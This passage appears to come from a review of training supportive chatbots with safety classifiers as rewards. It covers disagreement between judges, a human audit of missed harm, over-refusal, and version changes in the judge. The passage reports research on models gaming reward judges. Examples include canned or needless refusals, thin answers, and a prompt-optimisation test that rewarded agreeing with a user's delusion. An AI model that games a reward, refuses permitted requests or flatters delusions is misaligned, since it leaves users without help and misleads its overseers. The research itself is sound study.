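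The increase was concentrated in medical and mental-health requests, which is the most worrying detail for a supportive chatbot. Passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these requests. On other requests it rose by only 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. However, the researchers split the data this way only after seeing the results, the early period contained fewer than 60 medical and mental-health prompts per run, and gpt-oss's judgements showed no significant change. The finding is not yet reliable, but it is a good reason to test health conversations separately.

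### When the reference judges disagree

WildGuard looks like the best reward in the study by Qwen3Guard's labels. The share of harmful replies fell to 0.4% in one run and 0.6% in the other, and the amount of harm that WildGuard passed hardly changed. By gpt-oss's labels, however, that amount rose significantly in the first run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and rose from 1.18% to 1.54% in the second. Of the 310 replies that gpt-oss labelled harmful and WildGuard passed late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe.

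The gpt-oss judgements are probably at least partly right. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the average harm score was 0.018 for the original chatbot, but 0.046 and 0.031 after training with WildGuard. Also, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both guard classifiers, so they may well miss the same replies. Lee and colleagues' own rule calls for a human audit of these runs, but the audit covered only runs with Jev.

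Reference judges should differ from the reward judge. If the developer had used only Qwen3Guard, harm would have appeared to fall almost to zero.

### What people thought of the confident misses

For the audit, two annotators labelled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe or controversial. Eight of these 60 (13.3%, confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%) were harmful according to the final human labels.

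The annotators agreed on about 85% of the replies that both had judged, but kappa was only 0.21. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. One annotator or the other considered 20 of the 60 disputed replies harmful, but they never both considered the same reply harmful. The share of real harm among these replies is therefore 0% if a harmful label requires both annotators, 13.3% if the designated annotator decides, and 33.3% if either annotator is enough.

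Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judge, Qwen3Guard, overstates the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. That correction is probably too large, because it covers only replies that Qwen3Guard flagged. The final labels also marked two of 83 substantive replies as harmful when both Jev and Qwen3Guard had called them safe. Substantive replies were only 5.5% of those that both judges passed, so the harm missed by both comes to about 0.13%. By Qwen3Guard's labels, roughly 1% of replies in the audited runs were harmful ones that Jev had passed, and dividing this by nine gives a corrected figure of 0.11%. Including the harm that both judges missed would roughly double that figure and bring the overstatement closer to fourfold. This estimate is very rough because it rests on just two replies.

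The audit is weaker evidence on whether passed harm fell, because it sampled only the end of training. In the first main run, Qwen3Guard's estimate of passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. If the true amount stayed level, the share of these flagged replies that people consider harmful must have risen 2.7-fold during training. This seems unlikely, since Welbl and colleagues found that a classifier's flags became less reliable as filtering made toxic text rarer. The increases with the 0-or-1 reward and with WildGuard are less certain, because nobody audited those runs and people might find most of the additional flagged replies acceptable.

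The audit also weakens the evidence that stronger judges share Jev's blind spot. Of the ten replies that Jev confidently passed but whose final label was harmful, gpt-4o-mini flagged none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged the same one. But the two annotators did not agree that any of the ten was harmful. A judge that shared the more lenient annotator's standard would also have missed nearly all of them, which would reflect a difference of opinion more than a failure to see the harm. Coercion and dependency would probably raise the same difficulty, because people often disagree about them.

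### The cost in helpfulness and refusals

A chatbot can avoid harmful content by refusing or by saying very little. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a version of the reward with a helpfulness term. For ordinary and borderline prompts, Jev also rated from 0 to 4 how well the reply fulfilled the request, and the reward became that rating divided by 4, minus the probability of a refusal. The table shows the final results, with one figure for each of two runs. HarmBench counts harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard measure over-refusal with requests that sound risky but deserve an answer. The last column shows how gpt-oss judged the trained chatbot's answers to 805 general instructions against the original chatbot's.

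| Chatbot and reward | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, safety only | 4.0% / 15.3% | 6.0% / 7.2% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 6.8% / 8.0% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | – |
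| Qwen, safety only | 5.3% / 4.7% | 10.0% / 20.8% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 24.4% / 10.4% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

Without the helpfulness term, both chatbots became much safer and much less useful. Llama's answers to general instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283. The reward for ordinary prompts depended only on whether the reply was a refusal, so a thin answer received the same reward as a thorough one. With the helpfulness term, Llama's answers beat the original model's, although they were still shorter, and Qwen regained most of its lost usefulness.

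The term did not solve over-refusal. Refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard were higher with it than without it in three of the four pairs of runs. The two Qwen runs with identical rewards ended with refusal rates of 70.2% and 26.6%, so chance in training can affect refusals more than the design of the reward does. Over-refusal is a serious problem for a supportive chatbot, because people in distress often ask about subjects that sound dangerous.

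Results also varied a lot within a run. One Llama run with the safety-only reward gave harmful answers to 3.3% of HarmBench requests after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300. One run that learned from gpt-4o-mini's verdicts gave harmful answers to 73.0% after 100 steps, far worse than the original chatbot, and to 1.7% after 200. Lee and colleagues sensibly recommend testing several saved versions of a model. Each reward had only two runs, so small differences between rewards in the table mean little.

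Passing uncertain replies to gpt-4o-mini during training made over-refusal worse. On Llama, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% for Jev alone, with no clear gain in safety. This may be because gpt-4o-mini flags many harmless replies. In the audit, it flagged 58.1% of the harmless replies about which Jev was uncertain, while catching seven of the nine harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8% and caught eight, so passing uncertain replies to a better judge might increase over-refusal less.

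### Rewards that favour refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show the effects of a reward that favours refusal. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and refuse the risky ones. Their simplest reward checked only whether the model had refused, using a list of stock refusal phrases. The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky question and lost 3 for answering it, while on a harmless question it gained 1.5 for answering and lost 1.5 for refusing.

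The main training set was 36% risky questions and 64% harmless ones. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that refused every question would average a reward of +0.12, while one that answered every question would average −0.12. GRPO reduces this imbalance, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 6 points count no more than a gap of 3. But a second training set added ambiguous questions, on which refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5. Scaling the rewards doesn't change which reply scores higher, so GRPO still favours refusal on these questions in every group that contains both kinds of reply.

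A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each reply was "reward hacking", which included needless refusals, canned refusals and answers too cautious to be useful. The table shows the rates of reward hacking after training without ambiguous questions.

| Model size | Reward for refusing or answering | Plus overlap with a reference answer | Plus mentions of objects in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
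| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited the reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters, the simplest reward made 54.9% of replies worse than before reinforcement learning. Comparing replies with a reference answer helped at every size. Adding a check for words that named objects in the image then made results slightly worse at every size, since a model can easily pass the check by mentioning an object without using what the image shows. When the researchers used a large model to judge whether answers to questions about charts were based on the image, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

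No humans checked these rates, and the judge comes from the same model family as the trained models. The definition of hacking mainly covers unhelpful caution, so the rates measure over-refusal more than harmful responses.

Yao and colleagues also ran an extreme test in which one fixed refusal sentence earned the highest reward for every question. Hacking occurred in 48% to 53% of replies with GRPO and in 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. A third algorithm, DAPO, produced as much hacking as RLOO in the smallest model but slightly less than GRPO at 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues used only GRPO, so another algorithm could have exploited the same judges more.

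Scores for coercion and dependency also favour empty replies, because a reply that ends the conversation puts little pressure on the user and creates little reliance. Manir and Oates's utility function gives supportiveness little weight, so reinforcement learning on it could easily produce a polite but unhelpful chatbot.

A developer might find such shortcuts with less computation by optimising the chatbot's instructions before training its parameters. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had one language model repeatedly revise another's instructions to raise its reward. In one test, the reward was higher for agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. This strategy was usually explicit in the optimised instructions but rarely appeared in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning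 also needed 20 to 160 times as many replies from the model. Biddulph and Carroll mostly told the optimiser to look for exploits, and they chose exploits that need no reasoning, so the contrast may be smaller in other settings. Still, reading a page of optimised instructions is an easy way to learn what a new coercion scorer rewards.

### When the judge changes

A judge that passes all four stages can change afterwards. TypeSafe AI announced in its release post for *Jev* 1.14.0 that the default version would switch from 1.13.0 within a week. It planned to give 60 days' notice before retiring 1.13.0 and 30 days before retiring 1.14.0. A developer who requests the default version could therefore train two chatbots a few days apart against different judges without noticing, so it is safer to request a version by number.

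After an update to the judge, Lee and colleagues would repeat the offline checks, keep the old threshold if it still meets the 95% rule, and repeat the trial under training. Choosing a new threshold for version 1.14.0 would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 labelled replies. If a different judge replaced the old one, they would repeat all four stages.

Repeating the offline checks with the new version cost 14 cents for all 4,324 items. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and neither had any confident false alarms. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the collection.

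These figures are reassuring about how many replies the judge misses, but they don't show whether the two versions miss the same ones. The 30 original misses were only 1.9% of the items in their collection, so many of them could have changed even if the versions disagree on only 1% or 2% of items. Some disagreement is also noise. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers sent identical requests to Jev twice. For a few more cents, researchers could list the misses that the two versions share and run the old version twice to measure the noise.

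The training trial is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues used version 1.13.0 for Llama and 1.14.0 for Qwen, and can't separate the update's effect from differences between the chatbots. Developers who build their own scorer don't depend on a vendor's schedule, but they face the same problem. Retraining the scorer on fresh labels, a common remedy for over-optimisation, changes the judge, so they have to repeat the checks.
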